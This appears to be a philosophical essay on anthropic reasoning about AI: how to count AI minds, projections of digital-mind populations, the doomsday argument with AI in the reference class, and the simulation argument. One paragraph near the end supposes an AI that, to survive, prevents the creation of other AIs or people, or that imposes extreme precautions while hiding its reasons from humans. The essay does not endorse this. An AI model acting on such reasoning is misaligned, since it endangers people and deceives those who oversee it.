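Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up a home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in AIs from other companies. You could count the agent and its copies as one AI, because they start out identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory. The number can also change from minute to minute, since such agents can split, merge and disappear. Arbel and colleagues want courts to know which AI to penalise, so they look for units with stable and coherent goals. Those may not be the units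 that anthropic reasoning needs, which are ones you might have been.

### What to count

Suppose a company trains one language model and runs it on 10,000 groups of chips, where it holds a billion conversations a year of 1,000 tokens each. The model runs through its network once for every token (a word or part of a word), and each run is called a forward pass. These invented figures show how much the count of observers depends on the unit. The last column gives the probability of being human if the reference class contains 100 billion humans and the AI observers counted from this one year of use.

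| What counts as one mind | Number | Probability of being human |
|---|---|---|
| the trained model | 1 | almost 100% |
| each group of chips | 10,000 | almost 100% |
| each conversation | 1 billion | 99% |
| each forward pass | 1 trillion | 9% |

Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review the arguments for each unit in *Where is the Mind?*. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the trained model as the unit because it is an abstract object that stays the same throughout a conversation and behaves very differently from one conversation to another. The chips are no better, because a server in New York may process one part of a conversation and a server in Texas the next, and a single chip works on many conversations at once.

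Beckmann and Butlin think the strongest of the established candidates is the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues even if the company switches models partway through. The two views usually give similar totals, though a conversation with one such switch contains two virtual instances and one thread. However, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) notes that a virtual instance may persist from one conversation to the next. An assistant that remembers a user for years might then be one subject instead of thousands.

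The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that nothing lasting spans a conversation, because successive forward passes share only the transcript and the model's fixed weights. He considers the hardware and the single forward pass the only plausible candidates for consciousness. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the passes share much more, because later passes retrieve information that the model stored while processing earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction that follows the first hundred tokens draws on 64,000 of these links. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the mind is a persona, a character that training leads the model to adopt. If one persona spans all the conversations, the number of minds could fall from a billion to one.

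### How many there might be

*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller 2026), a report for Rethink Priorities, gives the most detailed projection. It avoids much of this dispute by counting digital minds as users encounter them, so a hundred virtual friends count as a hundred minds even if one model on one group of chips plays them all. A system qualifies if it has enough of five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. The report leaves open whether such systems are conscious.

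Shiller estimates the number of digital minds in two ways, from demand and from supply. The demand method is to list possible uses, such as virtual friends, tutors, robot pets, office workers and inhabitants of simulated worlds, and estimate the number of customers and the rate of adoption for each. The supply method is to multiply the world's AI computing capacity by the share that might go to digital minds, then divide by the capacity that one mind needs. In the moderate scenario for 2050, for example, 0.01% of 3.25 × 10^25 operations per second, divided by 1.4 × 10^12 operations per second for a mind the size of the small language model Llama-2 7B, gives 2.3 billion minds.

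| Year | Demand, median | Demand, high | Supply, moderate | Supply, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 4.8 million | 2.3 billion | 44 million | 508 million |
| 2035 | 253 million | 20 billion | 532 million | 13.8 billion |
| 2040 | 561 million | 42.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 113 billion |
| 2050 | 1.3 billion | 91 billion | 2.3 billion | 284 billion |

The high column assumes that every use reaches its upper limit at once, so it overstates the likely range. The abstract Shiller posted with the paper gives a figure in the hundreds of millions by 2050, lower than the median in the paper's tables.

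The choice of unit again makes a large difference. If a digital mind needs as much computing as Shiller's figure for a human brain, the moderate estimate for 2050 falls from 2.3 billion to about 3 million. Across scenarios, the supply figures for 2050 range from about a thousand minds to 222 trillion. Shiller treats the scenarios as lower bounds in one respect, because they leave out any speed-up in chip design that AI might bring.

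These figures also describe the population in a single year, while SSA requires a count of everyone who will ever exist. If the whole population were replaced every year, a population of 1.34 billion would take about 75,000 years to produce the 100 trillion minds of world B, and a population of 91 billion would take about 1,100 years. The strength of the argument from being human therefore depends mostly on what happens long after 2050.

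Shiller also offers a weighted count, which multiplies the number of minds by their active hours and by a "mindedness" score. Each of the five traits is rated 1, 2 or 3, and the ratings are added, squared and divided by 225. A virtual friend scores 0.87 but is active for only six hours a week. A virtual researcher scores 0.36 but gets through ten subjective years in each calendar year, so it counts more than a hundred times as much. Shiller designed these weights as a rough guide to moral and social importance, and the scale is arbitrary. For instance, a system with the lowest rating on every trait still scores 0.11. Still, the two examples show that a head count may be a poor guide to how much thinking takes place.

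### Subjective time

SSSA, which samples observer-moments, is the natural rule for anyone who wants to take this into account. It makes the dispute about units less important, because a billion conversations contain the same moments whether they belong to a billion minds or to one. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) describes one conception of AI selfhood in which a conversational self exists only while the system is responding and lies dormant in between. Such a self would have no observer-moments while the user was away.

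The number of forward passes seems far smaller when compared with the number of moments in human lives. A 50-year life lasts about 1.6 billion seconds. Even if every forward pass counted as a full second of experience, a trillion of them would equal only about 630 such lives.

In *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom suggests dividing observers into observer-moments of equal subjective time, which he defines as the amount of cognition and experience that actually occurs. If two computers run similar minds, the one with the faster clock produces more observer-moments per second. A hundred million minds that ran at a thousand times human speed for 50 years would have as many observer-moments as 100 billion humans who lived for 50 years each. In a class containing both groups, the faster minds would make up 0.1% under SSA, which counts observers, but half under SSSA, which counts observer-moments.

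The difference can also go the other way. If each of the 100 trillion minds in world B were a single conversation lasting ten subjective minutes, together they would have as much experience as about 38 million human lives of 50 years. Being human would then favour world A by only 1.0004 to 1, compared with 1,001 to 1 under SSA.

Bostrom's example compares similar minds on different hardware, so clock speed is enough to compare how much time each one experiences. But we can't use it to calculate how many human seconds a language model experiences when it writes a page, because no one knows which of its operations correspond to a moment of human experience.

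### Identical copies

If two computers run the same conscious program with the same inputs, there might be two experiences or only one. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls these views Duplication and Unification, and defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. Unification would also imply that nobody in an infinite universe could cause or prevent any human experience, because chance would produce every possible human brain state somewhere.

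Unification would also undermine evidence from cosmology, because a large enough universe would contain exactly one instance of each possible experience. People who measured the background radiation at 2.7 kelvin would be no more common than people who measured it at 3.1, whatever the true temperature was.

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff was the only explicit defender of Unification whom Bostrom found. The forum post *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* discusses a different objection, that the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so cannot matter. Bostrom's paper gives a partial answer. It considers a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious program. Someone splits every wire lengthwise with a sheet of insulation and then pulls the halves apart. Bostrom thinks the second stream of experience begins when the insulation goes in,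 because from then on the halves would compute different things if they received different inputs. He argues that if the insulation lets signals through at random, the number of minds can be a fraction, such as 1.78. The total can therefore still be meaningful when the boundary between copies is imperfect, because fractions can be added.

Whether identical runs count as one observer or many rarely matters for ordinary AI use, because two conversations with different users have different inputs and soon diverge. It would matter if someone produced world B by running one digital life 100 trillion times. Under Duplication, being human would still count against B by 1,001 to 1, but under Unification all those runs together would add only one member to the reference class.

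Shared hardware is a more realistic difficulty. In *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, Shiller (2025) points out that groups of chips often interweave the computations for many chats. Even if each chat would be conscious when run alone, it is unclear how to count them when they run together. Bostrom's test suggests counting them separately, since each chat would continue differently if its own user typed something else.

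### Pereira's argument from the size of minds

Minds might also differ in ways other than time. Like Standish's argument about ants, Pereira's 2017 argument starts from the puzzle that being human is surprising if the reference class includes every conscious animal. Standish concluded that most animals are not conscious, but Pereira changes how the sampling works.

He holds that a human mind contains more experience than a mouse's and so takes up a larger area of "consciousness-space". His rule, the Super-Strong Self-Sampling Assumption (SSSSA), is that you should reason as if you were a random point in all the experience that ever occurs, so a mind is more likely to be yours in proportion to its size. Similarly, a random point on the Earth's surface is probably in water because oceans cover most of it, even though there are more countries than oceans. One attraction of SSSSA is that a creature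 with a trace of consciousness gets only a trace of weight, whereas under SSA any consciousness at all would make it count as much as a person.

Under this rule, it should also surprise you to find yourself with a mind much smaller than the typical one. Pereira applies this to what Chalmers calls AI++, an AI that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His argument has three premises:

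1. If anyone creates one AI++, then humans or other AI++s will create many.
2. If there are many AI++s, they will account for most of the experience that ever occurs.
3. By SSSSA, AI++s probably do not account for most of it.

He concludes that we will probably not create an AI++. He adds that a single AI that kept growing would dominate just as thoroughly as many separate ones. The argument also lowers the probability of human-level AI, just as learning that a road is shorter than 100 miles makes it less likely to be at least 10 miles long.

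Premise 1 might fail if future computers mostly ran simulations of people like us. Pereira replies that a simulation can contain no more activity than the computer running it. A computer cannot simulate its own room in full and in real time, since the room contains the computer. Programmers could simulate more people by leaving out most of their surroundings, but he thinks those people would have an impoverished world unlike ours. This reply concerns the size of a simulation, and it barely addresses the objection, which is about how future owners of computers would divide them between simulated people and superintelligences.

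John Searle's Chinese Room argument challenges premise 2. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for answering Chinese questions. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them, and Searle thinks a digital computer is in the same position. Pereira replies that the person is only one part of the system, like a neuron in a brain, and that a whole can understand what its parts do not. He adds that, since Searle accepts that the brain is a kind of machine, engineers might still build a conscious superintelligence that worked more like a brain.

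The idea of size is the weakest point. Pereira admits that it's an open question whether human minds are large enough to make up for the greater number of other animals, and that testing this would require a workable measure. He suggests something like Φ, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness. But Giulio Tononi, who developed that theory, and Christof Koch argue that conventional digital computers would have almost no Φ whatever program they ran. If they are right, premise 2 fails under this measure for any AI on ordinary chips.

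AI++ is also defined by intelligence, but the weights depend on the amount of experience. A machine might far exceed us at mathematics and have no more experience than a mouse. On the related question of welfare, most experts in Caviola and Saad's survey doubted that digital minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity would contribute much to the total within ten years of the first digital mind.

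Premise 3 is also stronger than the rule justifies. Being human is evidence against a future that AI++s dominate, but someone with a high enough prior for that future should still expect it. Pereira concludes more modestly that the argument only suggests there may be some obstacle to superintelligence, without identifying one. In his 2020 paper he restates the weighted rule but reasons with plain SSA, and treats the choice between them as a separate question.

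### How much the weight matters

You can test the effect of a weight without knowing how to measure it. Give each human a weight of 1 and each digital mind a weight of w. The probability of being human is then

P(human | n humans, m digital minds) = n / (n + wm)

This is still 1 in world A, and it is 1/(1 + 1,000w) in world B, where m is a thousand times n. The table starts from even odds between A and B.

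| Weight of one digital mind | Evidence for A over B | Credence in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000,001 to 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 1,001 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 1/10 | 101 to 1 | 1% |
| 1/100 | 11 to 1 | 8% |
| 1/1,000 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 1/10,000 | 1.1 to 1 | 48% |

Weighting minds by computing power can give a digital mind a weight near a thousandth of a human's. Shiller uses 10^15 operations per second for a human brain, an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and 1.4 × 10^12 for a mind based on Llama-2 7B. If weight were proportional to computing power, the Llama-2 mind would have a weight of 0.0014, and being human would favour A by only 2.4 to 1. A mind based on the larger Llama-3 405B, at 8 × 10^14, would have a weight of 0.8, and the evidence would be 801 to 1. But computing power is a doubtful measure of experience, because running the same model with half the operations would halve the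 weight of its minds and so lower the chance that you were one of them.

The weight given to animals also matters. Adding 100 trillion conscious animals to both worlds cut the evidence for A to about 2 to 1 because each animal counted as much as a person. If each animal has a weight of a thousandth and each digital mind a weight of 1, the figure rises to 501 to 1. Pereira's rule therefore restores most of the strength that the evidence lost, provided that digital minds keep their full weight.

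Someone who is unsure of the weight should average the probabilities of being human under each possible weight. If you think digital minds in B are equally likely to have a weight of 1 or of a thousandth, the probability of being human in B is about 1/4, and your credence in B falls from 50% to 20%. Given B, your credence that the weight is 1 falls from 50% to 0.2%. As under the consciousness test, the number of copies becomes evidence about what each copy is like, so learning that a company will run 100 trillion copies of a program should convince you that each copy has a very small mind.

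## What the doomsday argument predicts under each choice

The argument from being human uses only the kind of observer you are, while the doomsday argument also uses your birth rank. Brandon Carter thought of it in the early 1980s, and John Leslie became its main defender. Leslie writes in *The end is nigh* (1996) that roughly one in ten of all humans who have ever lived are alive now. If humanity dies out soon, you live at an ordinary point in its history. If it colonises the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one human in ten million will have lived when you do. Leslie thinks you should be reluctant to believe you are so exceptional when you can easily believe that humanity will soon die out.

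SSA turns this into a calculation. If your reference class has N members in all and your birth rank is r, then

P(rank r | N members) = 1/N if N is at least r, and 0 otherwise

In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom starts with a credence of 5% that 200 billion humans will ever live and 95% that 200 trillion will. Taking into account a birth rank of 60 billion raises the credence in the smaller total to 98%. Leslie's estimate of the risk of extinction within five centuries rose less, from 5% to 40%, which multiplies the odds by about 13. He thinks the argument loses much of its force if the world is indeterministic, but Bostrom disagrees.

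N is the size of the reference class, so the forecast depends on whether AI systems belong to it.

### Three futures

We use the three futures below to show how the forecast changes, because Worlds A and B contain the same humans. In each future, your birth rank is 100 billion, rounded from the 109 billion births that *The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) takes from a demographic estimate.

| Future | Humans who ever live | AI systems |
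|---|---|---|
| early end | 200 billion | none |
| AI succession | 200 billion | 100 trillion, after the humans |
| long human future | 200 trillion | none |

Each future starts with a prior of 1/3. If only humans belong to your class, the class has 200 billion members in the early end and in the AI succession, and 200 trillion in the long human future. Your rank is therefore 1,000 times as probable in either of the first two futures as in the long human future. Your credence becomes about 50% in the early end, about 50% in the AI succession and 0.05% in the long human future. "Doom" here means only that biological humans die out, and machines may well carry on.

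If every mind belongs to your class, the AI succession has 100.2 trillion members, about half as many as the long human future. Your credence in the early end rises to 99.7%, which leaves the AI succession (0.2%) almost as improbable as the long human future (0.1%).

The step from one result to the other is the argument from finding yourself human. With n humans and m AI systems,

1/(n + m) = [n/(n + m)] × (1/n)

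The left side is the likelihood of your rank among all minds. On the right, the fraction in brackets is the probability of being human, and 1/n is the likelihood of your rank among humans. The probability of being human is 1 in the early end and in the long human future, and 1/501 in the AI succession. Someone who includes AI systems in the reference class is therefore using both the argument from being human and the argument from rank among humans, so any doubt about the argument from being human is also a doubt about the wider doomsday argument.

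The tests of membership give these results:

| Reference class | Early end | AI succession | Long human future |
|---|---|---|---|
| humans only | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |
| all conscious beings | 66.6% | 33.4% | 0.07% |
| all who can reason | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| only those with exactly your evidence | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The row for conscious beings assumes a 50% chance that the AI systems would be conscious. Nearly all of the 33.4% comes from succession by machines without experience, which is the kind of succession Leslie fears. He lists replacement by computers among the dangers facing humanity. Some AI researchers had suggested that this might be good, since computers could be happier, longer-lived and smarter than people. Leslie answers that it is far from clear that computers would ever be conscious and so have lives worth living.

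### AI as successor and AI as cause

In his essay for Edge, Raphael Bousso uses a reference class that includes machines. He holds that we are probably typical of any collection of intelligent beings, provided it is defined by general criteria and not crafted to make us special. He therefore doubts that there will be a vast or very long-lived machine civilisation, and he expects humans to die out within the next million years, with or without thinking machines. He adds that we can't infer from typicality whether AI will be the cause.

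An AI could destroy humanity without founding a populous civilisation. If a single system killed everyone and then ran alone for a billion years, it would add only one member to the reference class, so SSA would not make this future less probable than the early end. This future would become improbable only if we sampled observer-moments, or if we followed Bousso in treating it as surprising to live very early in time as well as to be among the first observers.

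Leslie hopes that the argument will persuade people to take more care, but which dangers should worry them more depends on the choice of class. If only humans count, the argument raises the probability of every future with few humans by the same factor, whether the cause is nuclear war, an engineered disease or replacement by AI. If all minds count, it raises the probability only of disasters that leave few minds behind.

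The difference is greatest for someone who is confident that intelligence will survive. Suppose you give the early end a prior of 1% and split the rest evenly between the AI succession and the long human future. You end up 98% sure that AI systems will replace us if you count only humans, but 87% sure that everything will end early if you count all minds.

Even the early end need not mean a catastrophe within a few generations, because the argument limits the number of births, not the number of years. If the population levels off at 12 billion and people live for 80 years, the remaining 100 billion births take about 670 years. If the population is instead 100 million and people live for 1,000 years, the same number of births takes a million years.

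Bostrom therefore prefers to state the conclusion as a list of alternatives:

- the prior probability of extinction is so low that we will probably survive for a long time even after the update;
- the population will shrink, which is compatible with very long survival;
- humans will turn into posthumans, who belong to a different reference class;
- infinitely many humans will live, in which case it is unclear what the argument implies.

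If posthumans belong to a different class, the argument shows only that the transition to posthumans will probably come before the number of humans who have ever lived becomes vastly larger than it is now. It would then predict technological change rather than extinction.

### Leslie's way of drawing the class

Leslie first responds that the problem may not matter much. As Bostrom reports in *The Doomsday Argument*, Leslie thinks the argument can at least warn us about the next few centuries, which would be heavily populated if nothing went wrong. He sees little chance that people will transfer human thought to machines in that time in a way that would make us call the machines human. Bostrom replies that many specialists expected machines with human-level thought before 2050. Leslie's response has since become less plausible, as the median respondent in Caviola and Saad's survey thought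 it more likely than not that digital minds will exist by 2100.

Leslie illustrates his main proposal with an urn of numbered balls in many colours. You want to know how many red balls it holds, but "red" is vague. You may decide whether pink counts, as long as you classify the ball you draw by the same standard. Similarly, Leslie sees nothing wrong with counting "our much-modified descendants" as human, even if they have three arms or godlike intelligence, or with leaving them out if you are interested in the future of people like those alive today. On this view, different reference classes answer different questions.

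Bostrom's first counterexample is a person with haemophilia who estimates how many haemophiliacs there will ever be from the number who have lived so far. This seems sensible only because we assume that haemophiliacs will remain a constant share of humanity. If gene therapy might eliminate the condition long before humanity ends, the person's early place among all haemophiliacs would be evidence that the therapy will succeed, and Bostrom doesn't think patients have such special evidence about medicine.

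His second counterexample concerns the people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose you are convinced that this group will die out exactly when humanity does, and you think there is a 25% chance that this will happen before 2100. The group is much younger than humanity, so using it as the reference class gives a higher probability of extinction by 2100 than using all humans does. The two classes therefore give incompatible probabilities for the same event.

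Leslie, following a suggestion from Carter, replies that suitable priors prevent absurd results. If your reference class is people born this week or later, you are very early in it, but the prior probability that humanity will end this week is tiny. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, answers that ordinary evidence fixes the prior, while the class can be drawn in many ways, each producing a different shift in probability. A single prior can compensate for at most one of these shifts. He proposes instead that nobody may define the class by reference to themselves. This rules out "everyone born since I was" but allows both "all humans" and "all minds".

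The same essay lists five classes that seem plausible: those who think about the doomsday argument, those who could understand it, those who have some idea of their place in human history, those who are self-aware, and those who are conscious. An AI system could meet the first three conditions whether or not it had experiences. None of the five is the class of biological humans, the one that makes the argument compatible with a vast machine civilisation.

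### One argument or several

Some authors think that having many classes does no harm. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, ranks people by how far north they were born. He was born at about 56 degrees north, and he imagines knowing nothing about what lies further north. The number of Scots born south of him gives him a rough estimate of how many were born north of him, and he can do the same for Britons, Europeans or the whole world. Each class yields an estimate of its own total, so he calls the ambiguity about which class to use "completely benign".

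Brewer and colleagues likewise think that one can run separate doomsday analyses for *Homo sapiens* and the whole genus *Homo*. Our birth rank is larger in the wider class, so the forecast for that class is more optimistic.

The three futures seem at first to support Brewer and colleagues. Both the human class and the class of all minds give a credence of about 99.9% that only 200 billion humans will live. The two classes give different credences about what comes afterwards, but Brewer and colleagues would not use a class of humans for that question.

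But the two classes lead to the same prediction about humans only because of how the example is set up. Suppose you can rule out the early end, so that either AI systems succeed us or 200 trillion humans live. The probability that AI systems succeed us is then 99.9% if the reference class is humans and 67% if it is all minds. The choice of class now changes the prediction of how many humans there will be, even though both classes include humans.

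This follows from splitting the likelihood into two factors. The wider class multiplies the human doomsday factor by the human share of all minds. If that share doesn't depend on how many humans live, it averages out, and both classes give the same forecast for humans. If machines are expected to replace humans, the share is small in exactly the futures where humanity ends early, so it doesn't average out. Simpson's example of the Scots avoids this problem because nobody supposes that other Europeans will fill the north of Scotland only if there are few Scots.

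### Whether the dependence refutes the argument

Neal considers the dependence on the reference class the biggest problem with the doomsday argument, and one of several reasons to reject it. In his most relevant example, our descendants colonise the galaxy only after they begin implanting computers in their brains. If implants exclude them from the class, the argument gives no reason to doubt that they will colonise the galaxy, which Neal finds ridiculous. If all but the first 200 billion people in the long human future have implants, a class of humans without implants has 200 billion members in each of the three futures, and each future keeps its prior probability of 1/3.

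His example is a strong objection to limiting the reference class to biological humans, since having an implant seems irrelevant to which observer you might have been. It is weaker against the other two tests. People with implants are conscious and can reason, so both tests include them, and the probability of a long human future stays at about 0.1%.

Neal also asks why the unit should be a person and not an intellectual community. There were many separate communities in the past, but modern communications have joined them into one. A civilisation able to colonise the galaxy would probably stay in touch and remain one community, while collapse would produce many again. If we treat our community as a random one among all communities, the argument therefore favours colonisation over collapse. A network of 100 trillion AI systems would count as one community, so the doomsday argument would no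 longer be an objection to an AI succession.

Including every successor in the reference class also causes a problem. Lacki examines a version whose class is "humanity and its inheritors". He starts with a prior that spreads credence evenly over orders of magnitude, and finds that the chance of the total reaching N is about the number of people so far divided by N. For 100 trillion minds and a birth rank of 100 billion, that is 0.1%. But some predictions about engineering on an astronomical scale imply more than 10^50 inhabitants. If you think there is even one chance in a billion that scientists have faked their data, no discovery could convince you that such a population was on its way, because a hoax would always be the more likely explanation. Someone who counts only humans could accept the same evidence of a vast machine population.

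In 1996, Bostrom neither fully accepted nor fully rejected the doomsday argument. He thought the reference class problem makes it hard to say exactly what the argument would show, and casts some doubt on whether it is valid at all. If no fact determines the right class, the argument's defenders have to say that one candidate must be correct even though nothing settles which, and he found that implausible.

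The doomsday argument depends on a disputed choice of reference class, but that alone doesn't refute it. Sea level forecasts depend on disputed facts about ice sheets, and we still learn something from them. Glaciologists can study the ice, but no observation would tell us whether AI systems belong in the reference class. Still, with equal priors, every candidate class that includes all 200 trillion people of the long human future makes that future very improbable. Someone who accepts SSA and such a class has a reason to expect fewer humans than they otherwise would, but the argument leaves open whether machines will follow them.

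### When an AI applies the argument to itself

An AI system could also apply the argument to itself. If it counts only AI systems and starts with Lacki's prior, it should be 95% sure that the total number ever created will be less than 20 times the number created so far. If the number created so far doubles every year, it will pass that limit in a little over four years, so the system should expect the creation of AIs to stop, or nearly stop, within that time. It should also think there is a 50% chance of this happening before the next doubling.

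A human and an AI who each count only their own kind will disagree even if they share everything they know. If the AI is the billionth of its kind, it puts the chance of there ever being 100 trillion AI systems at 0.001%, and the human's rank among humans has no direct bearing on that number. If both count all minds, their ranks are nearly the same, about 100 billion, and both put the chance of 100 trillion minds at 0.1%. This is a point in favour of counting all minds, since it is odd for two reasoners with the same facts to reach different forecasts only because one of them is a machine.

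Simpson's paper gives another reason to distrust the AI's narrow class. He warns against starting a class at a recent landmark. Few people have been born since the invention of nuclear weapons, but this is not evidence of an imminent apocalypse, because there is always some recent landmark to choose. He names strong AI as a landmark that was still in the future when he wrote. For an AI system, the arrival of AI is such a landmark. If 100 trillion AI systems follow us and use the narrow class, the first five trillion will be wrong, as early humans were, and the other 95% will be right.

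An AI may be better placed than we are to use the argument in one respect. Pereira points out that the people in Leslie's emerald experiment don't know which century they are in, whereas we know our place in history. Bostrom thinks the argument needs a situation in which you don't know your birth rank but have the rest of your evidence, and he could not find one for humans. A language model can be in something like this situation, since it may know a great deal about the world without knowing today's date. Suppose its developer will run it either a million times or a billion times, with equal probability, and it then learns that it is among the first million runs. SSA gives odds of 1,000 to 1 that the developer will run it only a million times, by the same reasoning as in the two-room case. But the model always knew which model it was, so it learns about its own period of use, not the future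 of all AI.

An AI that believed the forecast and wanted to survive would have a reason to prevent the creation of other AIs, or of people if it counted them, because the argument predicts a limit on births. One that wanted to protect humanity might impose extreme precautions against a danger it could not identify, and might hide its reasons from people who see no danger because they leave AIs out of the reference class. Both would have good reason to doubt the forecast before acting, since the same kind of inference treats a resolution to build 100 trillion minds unless it rains as evidence that it will rain. Present models may not be inclined to believe the forecast anyway, since their answers to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle agree with SIA, which cancels the doomsday argument.

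## Simulated people and the simulation argument

People who use the doomsday argument treat themselves as random members of a class even though they know roughly where in history they live. By contrast, if simulations can be good enough, people cannot tell from anything they have observed whether they are simulated.

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, built an argument on this kind of ignorance. He concludes that at least one of the following is true:

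- almost no civilisation at our level ever becomes "posthuman", which means acquiring most of the technology that physical laws allow;
- almost no posthuman civilisation is interested in running many simulations of people like its ancestors;
- almost everyone with experiences like ours is a simulated person.

### From computing power to a fraction of people

Bostrom starts from substrate independence, the thesis that consciousness depends on the right organisation of processes and not on the material that carries them out. He needs only the modest version that a computer would have subjective experiences if it reproduced the computations of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance at the level of single synapses. He does not assume that behaving like a human would be enough. He takes the modest version as given because he regards it as widely accepted.

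He then estimates the computation required. Simulating a brain might take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, and a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42. By his figures, simulating the mental lives of everyone who has ever lived would take between 10^33 and 10^36 operations, at most a millionth of what that computer could do in one second. (The factors he lists multiply to about ten times as much, which makes no difference to the argument.) Simulating the surroundings would take little extra computation, because programmers could leave out the inside of the Earth and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looked. He calls a simulation of this kind an ancestor-simulation.

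Let f_P be the fraction of human-level civilisations that become posthuman, N the average number of ancestor-simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. The fraction of people with human-type experiences who are simulated is then

f_sim = (f_P × N × H) / (f_P × N × H + H)

The top line counts simulated people per civilisation, and the bottom line adds the unsimulated ones. H cancels out. N equals f_I, the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running such simulations, multiplied by N_I, the average number that an interested civilisation runs. So

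f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Suppose one civilisation in a thousand becomes posthuman, one in a thousand of those is interested in running ancestor-simulations, and each interested one runs a billion. The product of f_P, f_I and N_I is then 1,000, so f_sim is 1,000/1,001, the same proportion as in world C. Since N_I could be far larger than a billion, f_sim stays close to 1 unless f_P or f_I is extremely small.

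In his *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers points out some loose assumptions in the formula. For example, people in the distant past did not have experiences much like ours, and many simulations may cover much less than a whole history. He thinks correcting for these changes the result by only a couple of orders of magnitude, which a large enough N_I can offset. A more serious gap is that robots or posthumans outside any simulation might have human-type experiences. If they outnumbered simulated people, all three of Bostrom's alternatives could be false.

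### From the fraction to your own case

To get from f_sim to a conclusion about you, Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle:

Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Bostrom argues that if you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and you have no information about which of them you are, your credence that you are simulated should be x. He compares this to having a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 60% of people carry it and you have not taken a test, your credence that you carry it should be 60%, even though your experiences differ from everyone else's. He also points out that if almost everyone is simulated and everyone bets that they are, almost everyone wins.

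If C is actual, simulated people also remember an early twenty-first century and expect simulations to come later, so you cannot rule out being one of them on the grounds that simulations lie in the future. *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom 2025) again appeals to bets, since almost everyone would be wrong if everyone guessed that they live before the simulations.

The simulation argument's indifference principle is weaker than the premise of the doomsday argument because it applies only when you do not know which person you are. You can therefore reject the doomsday argument and still accept the simulation argument.

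Bostrom avoids only part of the reference class problem by counting only people with human-type experiences. If you know which world is actual, the chance that you are simulated is the share of simulated people among everyone who seems to themselves to be a biological human. Adding chickens or digital minds that know they are digital to the reference class does not change that chance, just as the polar bears made no difference in Bostrom's dungeon. But if you do not know which world is actual, who else is in the class affects how probable each world is.

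### The three worlds together

Once world C is added to the comparison of A and B, you can no longer take "I am a biological human" as your evidence, since almost everyone in C who believes this is wrong. Your evidence is only that you seem to yourself to be one. If the reference class contains all conscious observers, and the digital minds are conscious, the probability of this evidence is 1 in world A, 1/1,001 in world B, and 1 in world C, where all 100.1 trillion people seem to themselves to be biological humans. Each world has a prior probability of 1/3.

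| Reference class | A | B | C | Chance that you are simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all conscious observers | 49.98% | 0.05% | 49.98% | 49.9% |
| everyone who seems to themselves to be a biological human | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| all conscious observers, if no digital mind is conscious | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |

The last column is the credence in C multiplied by 1,000/1,001, except in the bottom row. In that row the programs in C have no experiences, so you cannot be one of them.

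Digital minds who know what they are make your evidence less probable, because you might have been one of them and you aren't. Simulated people have the same evidence as you, so they don't change its probability, but they make you unsure which person you are. If B had ten times as many digital minds, your credence in B would fall by another factor of ten. If C had ten times as many simulated people, your credence in C would stay the same, but your chance of being an original human, given C, would fall from 1/1,001 to 1/10,001.

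For anyone who is sure that A is false, this reverses the effect of the argument from being human, which at first seemed to favour a future without digital minds. If they start from even odds between B and C and count all minds, they should be 99.9% confident in C and 99.8% confident that they are simulated, and so are digital minds themselves.

The worlds correspond roughly to Bostrom's three alternatives. In A nobody becomes posthuman, in B posthumans exist but do not simulate people like us, and in C they do. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's credence about evenly between the alternatives, which gives a probability of about 1/3 for being simulated, as in the second row. In a reply to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, he wrote that we are probably not simulated, and in 2025 he said only that the probability is substantial. Both remarks are compatible with 1/3. But if those thirds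 are priors and the reference class includes all conscious observers, the probability of B falls to nearly zero, unless there are few posthumans or they are not conscious.

A realistic version of C would also contain the posthumans who run the simulations. Suppose it has 100 billion humans, 100 trillion simulated people and 100 trillion openly digital minds. About half its members seem to themselves to be human. If it starts at even odds with A, the evidence that you seem human lowers its probability only to 1/3, compared with 0.1% for B. Simulated people weaken the update much as animals do, except that you might be a simulated person.

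### Whether your consciousness shows that you are not simulated

If you knew that no program can be conscious, you could conclude from your own consciousness that you are not simulated. Without that knowledge you cannot, because a conscious simulated person would be just as sure of having experiences as you are. Chalmers defines "humanlike" beings as sharing all the major signs for and against being simulated that we find in our own experience. He classes the impossibility of conscious simulated people separately, as a "sim blocker", a reason why most humanlike beings might not be simulated. He finds it fairly arbitrary that Bostrom assumes substrate independence at the start but leaves extinction as an alternative in the conclusion.

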